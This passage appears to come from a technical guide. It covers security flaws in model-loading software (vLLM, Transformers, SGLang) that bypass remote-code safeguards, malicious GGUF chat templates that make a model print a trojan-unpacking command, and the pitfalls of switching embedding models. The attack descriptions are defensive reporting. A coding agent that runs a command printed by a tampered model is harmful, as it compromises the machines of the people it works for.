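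Siddiq and colleagues analysed 612 online discussions and found that some developers wrongly thought turning the setting on only let the library read metadata. Others confused it with pinning a revision, which is one exact version of a repository. Pinning only fixes which code would run if the setting allowed it.

Operators have few other protections. None of the five model-sharing platforms in the study fully isolates the code that runs during loading. Hugging Face scans uploads, but its scanners mostly check weight files for malicious content, not the Python code beside them.

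### Four flaws, five CVEs

The first flaw, CVE-2025-66448, was in vLLM's configuration code for one family of models, Nemotron Nano VL. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-66448*, this code followed the auto_map entry and ran the code it pointed to, even when the remote-code setting was off. The entry could point to a second repository, so an attacker could publish a harmless-looking model and keep the malicious code elsewhere. Someone who inspected every Python file in the first repository would find nothing wrong. vLLM 0.11.1 fixed the flaw by deleting the configuration file and its class, as Miggo's *CVE-2025-66448* explains.

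vLLM's general loading code had the same fault. It loaded the modules named in auto_map without checking the setting, according to OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026), so the flaw was not limited to one family of models. This second flaw, CVE-2026-22807, affected versions 0.10.1 to 0.13.0, including the 0.11.1 release that had fixed the first. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026) notes that the code ran before the server handled any request, so the attacker didn't need access to the API. Version 0.14.0 fixed it.

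The third flaw, CVE-2026-27893, remained after both earlier fixes. In the files for two models, Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5, the developers had hard-coded the setting to "true" when loading part of the model. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) explains that the earlier fixes worked but covered different code paths. The first fix deleted nemotron_vl.py from the configurations folder, but one of the two faulty files was a different nemotron_vl.py in the models folder. A text search for the setting hard-coded to "true" would have found both faulty lines. Operators who installed 0.14.1 to fix the video flaw still had this one, which was not fixed until 0.18.0.

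CVE-2026-4944 is almost certainly the same flaw under a second number. Lutra Security's *Hardcoded trust_remote_code=True in vllm-project/vllm Bypasses User Security Control* (2026) describes the same fault in the same two files. Huntr, a bug bounty platform that also assigns CVEs, reserved the second number on March 26, 2026, the day GitHub published the first, and published it two months later. The second record classifies the flaw as path traversal, which is a different kind of fault. It also lists every version up to "latest" as affected, so a scanner that relies on it could keep flagging servers that run 0.18.0 or later.

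The fourth flaw, CVE-2026-41523, was in a check unrelated to the setting. A model's configuration can name an activation function, a mathematical function that vLLM applies to the model's output. vLLM looks the function up by name and is supposed to accept only names from PyTorch's collection. The developers wrote this check as an assertion, a statement that stops the program if a condition is false, but Python removes assertions when it runs in optimized mode. Without the check, according to Corgea's *vLLM*, which reproduces the advisory, vLLM would import and call whatever the configuration named.

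An attack required optimized mode and an operator who loaded a malicious cross-encoder, a type of model that scores how well a document matches a query. The advisory calls the result arbitrary code execution, but an attacker would probably need a further step to gain full control, because the name can refer only to code that Python can already find on the machine, and vLLM calls that code without arguments.

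Version 0.22.0 fixed the flaw. The advisory suggested replacing the assertion with an ordinary condition that raises an error, since Python never removes ordinary conditions. It also warned that about 20 places in vLLM call the same import function, which does no checking of its own, so a new caller could recreate the flaw.

Bandit, a common tool for finding insecure Python code, warns about assertions but rates them as low severity. In the Hugging Face repositories that Siddiq and colleagues studied, assertions accounted for 74,298 warnings, 78% of Bandit's total. A developer who sees that many could easily miss the one that guards a security check.

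| CVE | Published | Fault | Fixed in | What the repair missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | December 1, 2025 | one family's configuration code ignored the setting | 0.11.1 | the same fault in the general loading code |
| CVE-2026-22807 | January 21, 2026 | general loading code never checked the setting | 0.14.0 | two model files with the setting fixed to "true" |
| CVE-2026-27893, also CVE-2026-4944 | March 26, 2026 | setting fixed to "true" in two model files | 0.18.0 | the assertion, in unrelated code |
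| CVE-2026-41523 | June 22, 2026 | check written as an assertion | 0.22.0 | no further flaw known |

### Where the check belongs

vLLM's developers repaired these paths one at a time, as they had with the error messages that leaked memory addresses. Hugging Face took another approach in Diffusers, its library for image-generating models. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, describes flaws that the security company Zafran found there. Diffusers checked a repository's configuration during one download and loaded the code after another. An attacker who changed the repository in between, a gap of about 0.3 seconds, could pass the check and still have the code run. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the step that loads the code, which closed all the variants Zafran had identified.

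A check at that step also covers paths that nobody has thought of, as long as all outside code passes through it. It would have stopped vLLM's second flaw but not the third, because the two model files passed the loader a value indicating that the operator had agreed. Preventing the third flaw also requires the setting's value to come from the operator.

Transformers had a similar problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes how version 5.2.0 read the remote-code setting from the model's own config.json when loading LightGlue models, so whoever published the model could turn the setting on.

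Another Transformers flaw, CVE-2026-4372, let code run regardless of the setting. Since 2025 the library has been able to download kernels, small packages that speed up parts of a model on a GPU. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* explains that a field in config.json could name any repository as the source of a kernel, and Transformers would download and run its Python code. The flaw affected versions from 4.56.0 until the fix in 5.3.0, but only on machines that had the optional "kernels" package.

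Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions in six months. The "kernels" package had about 1.7 million in the same period, which means far fewer machines were exposed than the first figure suggests. After the fix, the setting applied to kernels from outside Hugging Face's official collection. The release notes mentioned a security problem in a single line, and the CVE was published 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

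A smaller flaw had no patch when CERT/CC published it in September. *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reports that Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a repository's Python file before asking the user for consent. The library didn't run the file without consent, but it kept the file even if the user refused, and a later load of a trusted model might use it.

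### Code inside weights and templates

The setting applies to Python files in a repository, but weight files can contain code too. PyTorch's traditional format stores weights as a pickle, so loading such a file can run code, just as reading a pickled network message can. To reduce this risk, PyTorch's weights_only option restricts loading to the types of objects that weights need.

In April 2025 the weights_only option turned out to have a flaw of its own, CVE-2025-32434. According to Pluto Security, a malicious file could run code even when the user had turned the option on. NVD scored the flaw 9.8, and PyTorch fixed it in version 2.6. Operators who had followed the advice to use weights_only were vulnerable until they updated PyTorch as well.

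SGLang had a simpler problem, CVE-2026-15976, in a web route that replaces a running model's weights. According to CERT/CC, when SGLang used its fallback method to read older weight files on this route, it turned off PyTorch's weights_only protection. The flaw is one of the six that CERT/CC published without patches in July 2026.

Chat templates are a less obvious place for code. A chat template arranges a conversation in the format a particular model requires, marking where each turn begins. Templates are usually written in Jinja, a small language with loops and conditions. A template can access ordinary Python functions unless the program runs it in a sandbox, which restricts what the template can do.

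Many people share models as GGUF files, which hold the weights, settings and chat template together. *SGLang CVE-2026-5760 (CVSS 9.8) Enables RCE via Malicious GGUF Model Files* (The Hacker News, April 2026) reported that a malicious template in such a file could run code on an SGLang server through the reranking endpoint, which sorts search results by relevance. The score of 9.8 looks high next to the 8.8 of vLLM's second and third flaws, since this attack also requires someone to load a malicious model first.

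Attackers have also used chat templates in attacks that don't depend on a flaw in the server. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows trojan at the end of GGUF files and later changed the chat template so that the model would print a command that unpacks the trojan. The attack works only if a person or a coding agent runs that command, so there may be far fewer victims than downloads. An agent with permission to run commands might run it without a person noticing.

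### What safetensors removes

Safetensors is a file format for weights that contains no instructions. It begins with a header that lists each array of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves. An entry in the header looks like this:

```
"layer1.weight": {
  "dtype": "F16",
  "shape": [4096, 4096],
  "data_offsets": [0, 33554432]
}
```

The entry describes a 4,096 by 4,096 table of two-byte numbers, which takes up the first 33,554,432 bytes of the data. The reader copies those bytes into memory, and nothing in the format can make it call a function. If a server accepts only safetensors files, pickled weights and flaws in weights_only no longer put it at risk. A server that falls back to the older format when it finds no safetensors file is still exposed, because an attacker can publish a model without one.

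Safetensors doesn't secure the rest of the repository. An attacker could exploit all four vLLM flaws and the kernel flaw in Transformers even if the weights were in safetensors, because the malicious code came from Python files or the configuration named the code to run. GGUF doesn't use pickle for its weights either, and the danger there was in the template. Safetensors also can't show who made a file or whether someone has replaced it, which takes a hash or a signature. It can't show that the weights are harmless either, since an attacker could train a model to give bad answers and save it in a valid file.

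Siddiq and colleagues say adoption of safer formats such as safetensors is low. Semgrep, one of the tools they used, found unsafe deserialization, mostly through pickle, more often than any other weakness in custom code. But it flagged under 5% of the Hugging Face repositories with such code, so its results are weak evidence about how many models still come with pickled weights.

### "Load only models you trust"

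Developers and vendors often respond to flaws like these by advising operators to load only trusted models. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* gives this as the mitigation for the two files with the setting fixed to "true". The advice helps because none of the vLLM flaws lets a stranger attack a running server without first getting a malicious model onto it. If the heating company ran one well-known model, downloaded once from the original publisher, it was at little risk from any of them.

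An operator who fully trusts a repository has little need for the setting. It matters most for models the operator is unsure about, such as a new one that a team wants to evaluate or the many that an automated test system loads every night. Telling these operators to load only trusted models doesn't replace the protection they thought they had. Red Hat rates the flaw "Important", partly because it overrides the operator's explicit choice.

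This answer is harder to apply to SGLang's flaw in loading new weights, because a stranger who can reach the route and name a repository can choose the model, however careful the operator was.

People also choose models by signs that attackers can fake. Pluto Security describes a malicious repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, that reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. It contained a program that stole passwords and keys, though users had to start it themselves. The low number of likes relative to downloads may mean that someone inflated the download count. If so, there were fewer victims, but download counts are an even worse guide to a model's safety.

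Familiar model names can also be misleading. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports large-scale impersonation of models such as Qwen2 on Hugging Face. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network, and people who thought they were running a model were mining cryptocurrency for the attacker. Hugging Face's verified badges for organizations help against impostors, but they confirm the publisher's identity, not the safety of its code.

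Even a well-chosen repository can change later. An attacker can take over a publisher's account, and the attacker whom Düzgün describes added the dangerous template after publishing the files. If a server downloads the newest revision each time it starts, a restart can bring in code that nobody has reviewed. Zafran pointed out that the owner of a popular repository could briefly add a malicious configuration, attack whoever downloaded it in that time, and then restore the original.

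Pinning a revision prevents most of this, but it may not cover a second repository. In vLLM's first flaw and the kernel flaw in Transformers, an unchanged configuration could fetch code from another repository, whose owner could replace that code at any time. To prevent that, the operator also has to block downloads while the model loads.

The heating company could test a new model on a separate machine that holds no credentials and can't reach the internal network. If the model works, the company could read any Python files that come with it, copy that exact revision to its own storage and let the production server load only the copy, with outgoing downloads blocked. This takes more work than naming a model and letting vLLM fetch it, particularly for a team that changes models every few weeks. It could also miss malicious code that does nothing harmful during the test. Pluto Security recommends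 keeping credentials out of any process that loads a model, which would limit what such code could steal, but the code could still read customers' requests, as in the NEAR AI breach.

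## How a changed embedding model alters search results

A search works only if the same model embedded the query and the documents. Switching to a new embedding model without re-embedding the documents can therefore ruin the results, even if the new model beats the old one on every test and produces vectors of the same length.

### A rotation that reverses the ranking

Suppose the heating company's assistant searches the company's documents before it answers. For simplicity, let each embedding have only two numbers, which give a direction on a flat page. Document A, a list of boiler fault codes, lies at 0 degrees, and document B, the warranty terms, lies at 90 degrees. A customer asks about the flashing light, and the old model places the question at 25.8 degrees. The question's cosine similarity is cos 25.8° = 0.90 with A and cos 64.2° = 0.44 with B, so the search returns the fault codes.

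The company then switches to a new model that places every text 60 degrees further round, which would put A at 60 degrees, B at 150 and the question at 85.8. The angles between the texts are the same as before, so the new model is as good as the old one when used on its own. But the index still holds the old model's embeddings of A and B.

| Query embedded by | Documents embedded by | Score for A | Score for B | Top result |
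|---|---|---|---|---|
| old model | old model | 0.90 | 0.44 | fault codes |
| new model | new model | 0.90 | 0.44 | fault codes |
| new model | old model | 0.07 | 0.997 | warranty terms |

The customer now gets an answer based on the warranty terms, which have an almost perfect score.

Ordinary training does not prevent such a rotation. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Embedding Models Meet* that training objectives usually depend only on the distances or dot products between embeddings. If *Q* is a rotation, then (*Qa*) · (*Qb*) = *a* · *b* for any two embeddings, so every orientation gets the same training score. A model's final orientation depends on chance factors such as its random starting weights.

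Software often catches a change in embedding length, because it can't compare a list of 384 numbers with one of 768. That check doesn't catch a change between models whose embeddings are the same length. Google's *Embeddings* describes two such models, gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2, which both return 3,072 numbers by default. Neo4j's *Migrate to a new embedding model*, a guide for one of the database company's libraries, warns that the library's automatic check "compares dimensions, not model identity".

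### From two numbers to 1,536

A mismatched query can still score high by chance when embeddings have only two numbers, but almost everything scores close to zero when they have many. For two unrelated directions in *d* dimensions, we can choose the axes so that one direction lies along the first axis. The cosine similarity is then the first coordinate of the other direction. The squares of that direction's *d* coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/*d*. The typical size of the similarity is therefore 1/√*d*, a result also given in the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). For embeddings of 1,536 numbers, a common length, that is 0.026.

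If a new model's orientation is unrelated to the old one's, a new query scores about 0 ± 0.026 against every old document, relevant or not. The search would still return a best match, which among a million documents would score about 0.12 by chance. The document the customer needs would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching the top ten. Some models' embeddings occupy a narrow range of directions, so the scores may cluster around a value other than zero, but the ranking is no more useful.

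Experiments broadly support this. Maystre and colleagues tested seven text embedding models in every combination on three search tasks, adding zeros to the shorter embeddings where the lengths differed. They found that search "fails almost completely" when one model embeds the queries and another embeds the documents. Search can also fail when the two models have the same design. In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained the same face recognition network twice, once on half of the people in a dataset (the old model) and once on all of them (the new model). Searches succeeded 59.3% of the time with the old model alone, 76.9% with the new model alone, and 0.0% when new queries were compared with old embeddings.

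The loss can also be partial. On a different dataset, used for recognising people across cameras, Shen and colleagues measured an average precision of 26.7% when they mixed two versions, compared with 42.9% for the old model alone. An operator may take longer to notice a loss of that size because many searches still work.

### Why an ordinary test passes

A typical automated test embeds a few sample documents and a question, then checks that the right document comes first. After a model change, the test embeds both the documents and the question with the new model, as in the second row of the table above, where the fault codes still rank first, scoring 0.90 to 0.44. Customers get the results in the third row, because their searches use embeddings in the live index that the test doesn't use.

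A test must use stored embeddings to catch the fault. The simplest test embeds a document again and compares the result with the embedding in the index. If the model and the text are unchanged, the cosine similarity should be almost exactly 1. In the two-number example it would be cos 60° = 0.5, and for two unrelated models that produce embeddings of 1,536 numbers it would be close to zero.

### An index with two generations of embeddings

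An index can also contain embeddings from both models. The company may change a setting and then keep adding documents, so that only the new manuals get new embeddings. Or a job that re-embeds everything may stop halfway. Neo4j warns that restoring the old settings after a partly finished job also leaves a mixture.

A query embedded with the new model gets meaningful scores only against documents embedded with that model. A newly embedded manual that is loosely related to the question might score 0.3, while the old manual that answers it scores 0.02. The old manuals effectively disappear from the results, though they are still in the index and the document count looks right.

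If queries come from the new model but older records still have embeddings from the old one, users can't find the older records. This can be harder to notice than a complete mismatch, since people checking the system often search for something they have just added. Neo4j therefore recommends running test searches for older records before reopening the system. If the queries still come from the old model, users can't find the new documents instead.

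### Thresholds that change meaning

Some systems act on the similarity score itself. A semantic cache saves money by reusing an earlier answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. Duplicate detectors and content filters often use a fixed cut-off too. *From Exact Hits to Close Enough* (2026), a study of semantic caches, uses cut-offs of 0.88 for near-duplicates, 0.75 for questions with the same meaning and 0.60 for a broader match in topic.

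Similarity scores depend on the embedding model. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu, 2026) compared two models on three collections of 100,000 queries. Two random queries had an average similarity of about 0 under MiniLM, a small and popular model, and between 0.69 and 0.76 under gte-base. A similarity cut-off of 0.55 worked for MiniLM but gave the cache a hit rate of 100% under gte-base, so almost any question would have received the answer to some other question.

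Switching from gte-base to MiniLM would cause the opposite problem. Kulkarni and colleagues set the gte-base cut-off to 0.85, far above MiniLM's typical score of 0.55 for a query and its nearest neighbour. A cache that kept 0.85 would rarely find a match, and the company would notice only a higher bill. With the same cut-off, a duplicate detector would miss duplicates, and a filter that blocks texts resembling known bad examples would block very little.

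Re-embedding every document doesn't solve this, because the two models' scores fall in different ranges. The operator also has to choose a new cut-off. Kulkarni and colleagues chose the score that had the same rank among gte-base's scores as 0.55 had among MiniLM's. This made the cache usable again, but hit rates still differed from MiniLM's by up to 19 percentage points.

Matching the old hit rate isn't enough either, since the old cut-off may have been poor. When Kulkarni and colleagues had a language model judge a sample of MiniLM's cache hits, it found that only 2.1 to 3.9% of the reused answers on two of the collections properly answered the new question. The judge was a fairly small model, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they are too low to ignore. To set the cut-off, the operator needs pairs of texts for which the correct decision is known. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic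 Caching* (2026) adds that the questions people ask change over time, so a cut-off needs maintenance even if the model stays the same.

### Training a new model to fit the old index

Whoever trains the new model can try to keep it compatible. Shen and colleagues introduced backward-compatible training in 2020 for this purpose. The old face model had a classifier, a final layer that assigned each embedding to a person. While training the new model, they also fed its embeddings to the old classifier and penalised wrong answers:

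total loss = loss with the new classifier + λ × loss with the old classifier

The old classifier only works if faces lie roughly where the old model put them, so the second term keeps the new model's embeddings in the old orientation, with λ setting how strongly. Simply penalising the distance between old and new embeddings of the same image didn't work, as the search rate against old embeddings rose only to 0.5%.

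With the old classifier, the rate was between 67.2 and 70.7%, depending on the variant, compared with 59.3% for the old model, without re-embedding any images. Using the old classifier also made the new model slightly weaker, at about 74% instead of 76.9% after full re-embedding. Compatibility failed in some cases, such as when the old and new models used very different training objectives.

Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues (2021), in *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems*, argue that backward compatibility can considerably limit the new model. They store extra information with each old embedding to help convert it later to the new model's space, without changing how the new model is trained. *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (2022) describes a method that trains each new version together with a conversion to the previous one, so that new embeddings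 can be converted step by step to match any earlier version.

All these methods require control over training. A company that downloads its embedding model or pays for access to one has to work with the embeddings it gets.

### Drift-Adapter

Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, a paper from the EMNLP conference, tested a method for companies in that position. The system embeds each query with the new model and then converts the result to the old model's space, so that the old index can stay in use. To learn the conversion, it needs a sample of documents with embeddings from both models. Vejendla used 20,000 such pairs per dataset and compared three kinds of mapping:

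- **A rotation**, *g*(*x*) = *Rx*, which turns the whole space and leaves the angles between embeddings alone. A standard calculation, the orthogonal Procrustes method, finds the best one directly.
- **A low-rank mapping**, *g*(*x*) = *UV*ᵀ*x* + *t*, which squeezes the embedding into 64 numbers, expands it again and shifts it.
- **A small neural network**, *g*(*x*) = *x* + *W*₂σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂, which adds a learned correction to the embedding. Because σ is a curved function, the correction can vary from one region of the space to another.

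The tests used three text collections and one image collection, each with a million items and 10,000 queries. The text tests upgraded from MiniLM to MPNet, and the image tests from a smaller to a larger version of CLIP. The table shows top-ten recall as a share of the recall that full re-embedding would give.

| Collection | No mapping | Rotation | Low-rank | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
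| AG-News | 65.2% | 97.4% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| DBpedia-14 | 58.9% | 96.8% | 97.9% | 99.0% |
| Emotion | 72.3% | 95.3% | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| LAION images | 63.5% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 97.8% |

The mappings added less than 10 microseconds to a query, and 5,000 pairs were enough to recover over 97% on AG-News. The small network did worse when the models had less in common, recovering 71.5% in an upgrade from GloVe, a much older method that averages word embeddings. When Vejendla distorted two halves of a collection in different ways, one network for the whole collection recovered 85%, while a separate network for each half recovered 94%. Real queries about rare names or on the border between two topics were the most likely to fail.

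In a simulated migration that re-embedded 5% of the items every hour, recall stayed above 95% for a day if the system also retrained the mapping hourly. With a mapping trained only at the start, recall could fall to about 83%.

The "no mapping" column's loss of 28 to 41% is serious, but it is hard to reconcile with the almost complete failure that Maystre and colleagues found, and that Shen and colleagues found for faces. MiniLM also produces 384 numbers and MPNet 768, so comparing them requires padding or cutting one, and Vejendla doesn't explain how the text tests did this. The column is therefore weak evidence that an accidental mismatch would leave most results intact.

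The high recovery figures also may not hold for other model pairs. Vejendla counted a result as correct if it was in the new model's top ten, but trained the mappings to reproduce the old model's embeddings. A mapping that did this perfectly would return the old model's results. A score of 99% therefore suggests that MiniLM and MPNet agreed on nearly every top-ten result in these collections. Other model pairs don't agree this closely.

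The compute estimates also conflict. Vejendla puts re-embedding a million texts at about 100 GPU-hours in one comparison and at 0.5 to 1 GPU-hour in another. The claim that the mapping cuts GPU time more than a hundredfold depends on the higher figure. The lower figure is consistent with the paper's estimates for larger collections, such as 3 to 6 GPU-weeks for a billion items. At the lower figure, re-embedding takes 15 to 60 times as long as training the mapping, which takes one to two minutes, so the mapping saves at most an hour of GPU time. Vejendla acknowledges that a company that wants the new model's full quality will still have to re-embed its texts later.

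### A harder test in 2026

*When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested five kinds of mapping, including versions of Vejendla's three, on 15 pairs of models. Most tests used a million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries with human judgments of which passages answer them. These judgments make it possible to compare the mappings with the old model as well as the new one.

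Upgrading from MiniLM to bge-base raised recall in the top ten from 0.8335 to 0.8805. The old model already achieved 94.7% of the new model's recall, so a mapping is worth using only if it recovers more than that. The best mapping recovered 64%, so the company would have got better results by keeping MiniLM.

Only one of the 15 pairs, two models from the Qwen3-Embedding family, had a mapping that beat the old model, and the gain was 0.0044. For two code-search models, the best mapping recovered 99% of the new model's recall but still did worse than the old model, because the new model was barely better than the old one.

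Zhao and colleagues also found that, in ten pairs of text models, between 11 and 29% of the new model's top ten results lay outside the old model's top 50. This suggests that Vejendla's recovery of 98 to 99% was a favourable case. Chivukula, Wang and Yoon of Google (2026) got similarly modest results in *ERA* when they mapped queries from one Google model into another's index. On a scale where 1 means the same top ten as the index's own model, their method scored between 0.53 and 0.77 on five datasets.

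Maystre and colleagues are more optimistic. Upgrading only the query model, with a rotation fitted on 10,000 documents, substantially improved search in two of their three tasks. They also proved that if the two models' similarities differ by a root mean square of δ, the average squared distance between matching embeddings after the best rotation is at most √(2*d*) × δ, where *d* is the number of dimensions. For 1,536 dimensions and δ = 0.01, this guarantees an average similarity of at least 0.72. The error for real models was well below this limit, but it can still be larger than the gap between the right document and the next one.

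The two studies used different models and tasks, which probably explains much of their disagreement. A weak old model is also easier to outperform. A company can't tell in advance which result it will get, so it should test a mapping on its own documents and compare the results with the old model's.

That comparison assumes the old model is still available. If a provider has withdrawn it, the alternative to a mapping is a search that returns noise, so recovering 64% is much better. Vejendla says that the method can't be trained as described without the old model. But the index already contains the old embeddings, and Chivukula and colleagues train their mapping on stored embeddings like these. The company needs only the text of a few thousand documents and the new model.

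### Ways to migrate an index

The safest way to change models is to build a second index with the new model while the old model and index continue to serve customers. When the new index is complete and tested, the company switches the query model and the index at the same time, so each query is compared only with embeddings from the same model. Until the switch, the company has to store both indexes and add every new document to both.

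While changing embedding models, some companies search both the old and new indexes and merge the results. Each query must be embedded separately for each index, using the model that built that index. Merging by score would favour the model that gives higher scores, such as gte-base over MiniLM, so merging by rank is safer. Using both indexes lets a company switch gradually, but Vejendla estimates that it doubles the resources needed to serve queries.

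Zhao and colleagues favour a newer method for large collections. The old index supplies 50 candidates for each query, and the new model embeds and ranks them. The system keeps these new embeddings and embeds the remaining documents in the background. In tests on all 8.8 million MS MARCO passages with three pairs of models, recall stayed within 0.01 of the new model's, although the queries required new embeddings for only 3.75% of the passages. The method slows queries, since embedding 50 documents took between 31 and 187 milliseconds on one GPU.

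| Method | Needs the old model for queries | Quality during the change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a second index, then switch | until the switch | the old model's | storage for two indexes |
| Let both indexes answer | yes | between the two | double serving cost, difficult merging |
| Map new queries to the old index | no | often below the old model's | quality is hard to predict |
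| Re-rank the old index's candidates | yes | close to the new model's | slower early queries |

With any of these methods, the company must re-embed the whole collection before it can retire the old index. The methods differ in when the company does this work and what search results customers get in the meantime.

The heating company should build a second index and switch to it, because re-embedding its 10,000 pages would take under a minute of GPU time at Vejendla's lower estimate. A mapping or a re-ranking system would take far longer to set up than it would save. With a billion documents, re-embedding would take several GPU-weeks, which may justify setting up one of those systems.

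The company should first check whether the upgrade is worth making. In one of the ten MS MARCO text upgrades that Zhao and colleagues tested, the new model was no better than the old one. They also found that measuring the difference between the models on a sample of the collection can give a wrong figure, usually one that is too small.

Before the switch, Neo4j recommends checking that every document has an embedding of the right length, then running searches with known answers. The company also needs the original text, prepared in the same way as future documents, because it can't compute the new embeddings from the old ones. It should empty any semantic cache or re-embed its entries, and set new cut-offs when it switches. If something goes wrong, it has to restore the old model, index and cut-offs together.

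## OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and what an embedding pin must cover

A company can plan a migration only if it knows that its embedding model is changing. When a provider hosts the model, the customer sees only the model's name and the vectors it returns. On OpenAI's developer forum, users of text-embedding-3-small have discussed a fault that OpenAI acknowledged, several suspected changes that nobody has confirmed, and a retirement notice that OpenAI sent by mistake.

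### Three hours of zeros

In the forum thread *Embedding Model Outage*, users reported that text-embedding-3-small was returning 384 zeros instead of the usual 1,536 numbers. One estimated that this affected about half of the responses. Another saw it only with base64, an encoding that packs the numbers into compact text, and avoided it by requesting decimal numbers.

The reports fit an incident of February 12, 2026. According to Pingoru's *high error rate in text-embedding-3-small* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status notice, OpenAI identified the problem at 14:39 UTC, applied a fix at 16:10 and declared the incident over at 17:52. Those times span 3 hours and 13 minutes, though the fault may have begun earlier. IsDown's *high error rate in text-embedding-3-small* (2026) puts the duration at about three hours. One forum user stopped seeing errors at around 17:30 UTC, well after OpenAI had marked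 the service as working again.

OpenAI classed the incident as minor and described it as "elevated errors", then later warned of slow responses. It didn't mention zeros. Customers who relied on the notice would have looked for failed requests, but these requests appeared to succeed, so a program that retries after an error would not have retried them.

OpenAI hasn't published a cause. The servers may have sent one byte for each number instead of four, though this is a guess. Each number in the base64 format takes up four bytes, so 1,536 zero bytes would decode to 384 zeros, which could explain the odd length.

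A vector of zeros is useless for search. Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so the calculation becomes 0/0. Some programs stop with an error. Others, including a code sample in Google's embedding guide, treat the similarity as 0, so every document ties and the order of the results is arbitrary.

An index that accepts only vectors of 1,536 numbers would have rejected the short ones. Without such a check, a company that added 1,000 documents that afternoon might have made about 500 of them impossible to find. They would have stayed that way after the incident ended, until somebody found the bad vectors and embedded the texts again.

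Three checks on each response would have caught the fault. The embedding should contain 1,536 numbers. Its geometric length should be very close to 1, because OpenAI scales its embeddings to that length. The model name in the response should match the one requested. The first user to report the fault saw "text-embedding-3-small-api-ev3" instead of the normal "text-embedding-3-small".

### Suspected changes

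Some users later reported embeddings of 384 numbers again, in the forum thread *Random 384 dimension embeddings from text-embedding-3-small*. One saw them in several services at once, and another got them even after setting the length. A forum member tested the model twice without reproducing the problem and asked for the IDs of affected requests. Several independent reports make a fault likely, but nobody in the thread confirmed one.

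*Has text-embedding-3-small changed?* provides weaker evidence. A user reported "quite different results" on short English phrases between March 26 and 29, 2026, and asked whether they could pin a version. Someone replied that OpenAI's embedding models had not changed in quite some time and suggested checking the user's own code for changes. It is unclear whether that person spoke for OpenAI. The user hadn't posted any embeddings, so others had nothing to compare.

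In an older thread about OpenAI's previous embedding model, *Have there been changes in text-embedding-ada-002-v2?*, a user describes grouping about 100 Dutch sentences by meaning in April, with decent results. When the user repeated this later, first through Microsoft's Azure and then through OpenAI, the groups were much worse. In one sentence's embedding, 30 numbers had changed sign.

Sign changes are poor evidence that the model changed. Another user embedded one text twice and found four sign changes, all in numbers no larger than 0.00016 in magnitude. A typical number in an embedding of this length is about 1/√1536, or 0.026, which is more than 150 times as large. A tiny rounding difference can change the sign of a number that close to zero without affecting any search. The first user found more sign changes, thirty, but the cosine similarity between the April embedding and the new one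 would have been far more informative. That user apparently still had both embeddings.

### When identical calls disagree

Even an unchanged model can return slightly different embeddings for the same text. A GPU doesn't always add numbers in the same order, and because computers round after each addition, a different order can change the last digits. In *Embedding Model Determinism, big difference*, a user measured the similarity between a question and a paragraph 100 times. The scores ranged from 0.824468 to 0.824574, a spread too small to matter in most searches.

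The user who started that thread had found a much larger difference. For the text "War Stories On The Path To Least Privilege", two consecutive calls to text-embedding-3-small usually gave embeddings that were identical or had a similarity of 0.9999994, but about a quarter of the time the similarity was only 0.9683.

Another user posted an AI-written diagnosis that blamed the calculation, because the code didn't divide by the lengths of the vectors. The original figures rule this out. For two vectors of length 1, the distance *D* between them fixes their similarity:

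cos = 1 − *D*²/2 = 1 − 0.2518²/2 = 0.9683

The user's code had calculated the distance separately, and the two results match, so the embeddings had length 1 and the difference was real.

These results fell into two groups, whereas rounding alone would probably produce a range of values. Perhaps some of OpenAI's servers ran different hardware or software. If a share *p* of calls gets the less common version, two calls differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so if 25% of pairs differ, *p* is about 15%. A customer who embedded this text once in March and once in April could easily have concluded that the model had changed.

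Anyone who suspects a change needs embeddings saved before it, plus several new embeddings of each text made with the same settings. If dozens of old embeddings match the new ones as closely as the new ones match each other, the model almost certainly hasn't changed, and the problem is probably in the customer's own system. If most of them match much less closely, something that affects the embeddings has changed, and the request IDs may help the provider find out what. Worse search results alone don't show that the embeddings have changed, because new documents or a change in how the application splits texts can also make results worse.

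### What a model name promises

OpenAI offers dated versions of many chat models, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Its page *text-embedding-3-small* says these snapshots let users "lock in a specific version", but the only snapshot it lists for this model is the plain name. Taken literally, this means the name always refers to the same version, though customers have no more specific identifier to request or check against. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* defined "legacy" models as those that no longer receive updates, which leaves open whether other models do.

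Azure hosts the same model but gives it a separate version number, listed as "Version: 1" in Microsoft's *text-embedding-3-small*. That number can matter when comparing a model on Azure and OpenAI. In 2024, Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* listed two versions of ada-002, so anyone comparing that model across the two services had to know which version Azure was running.

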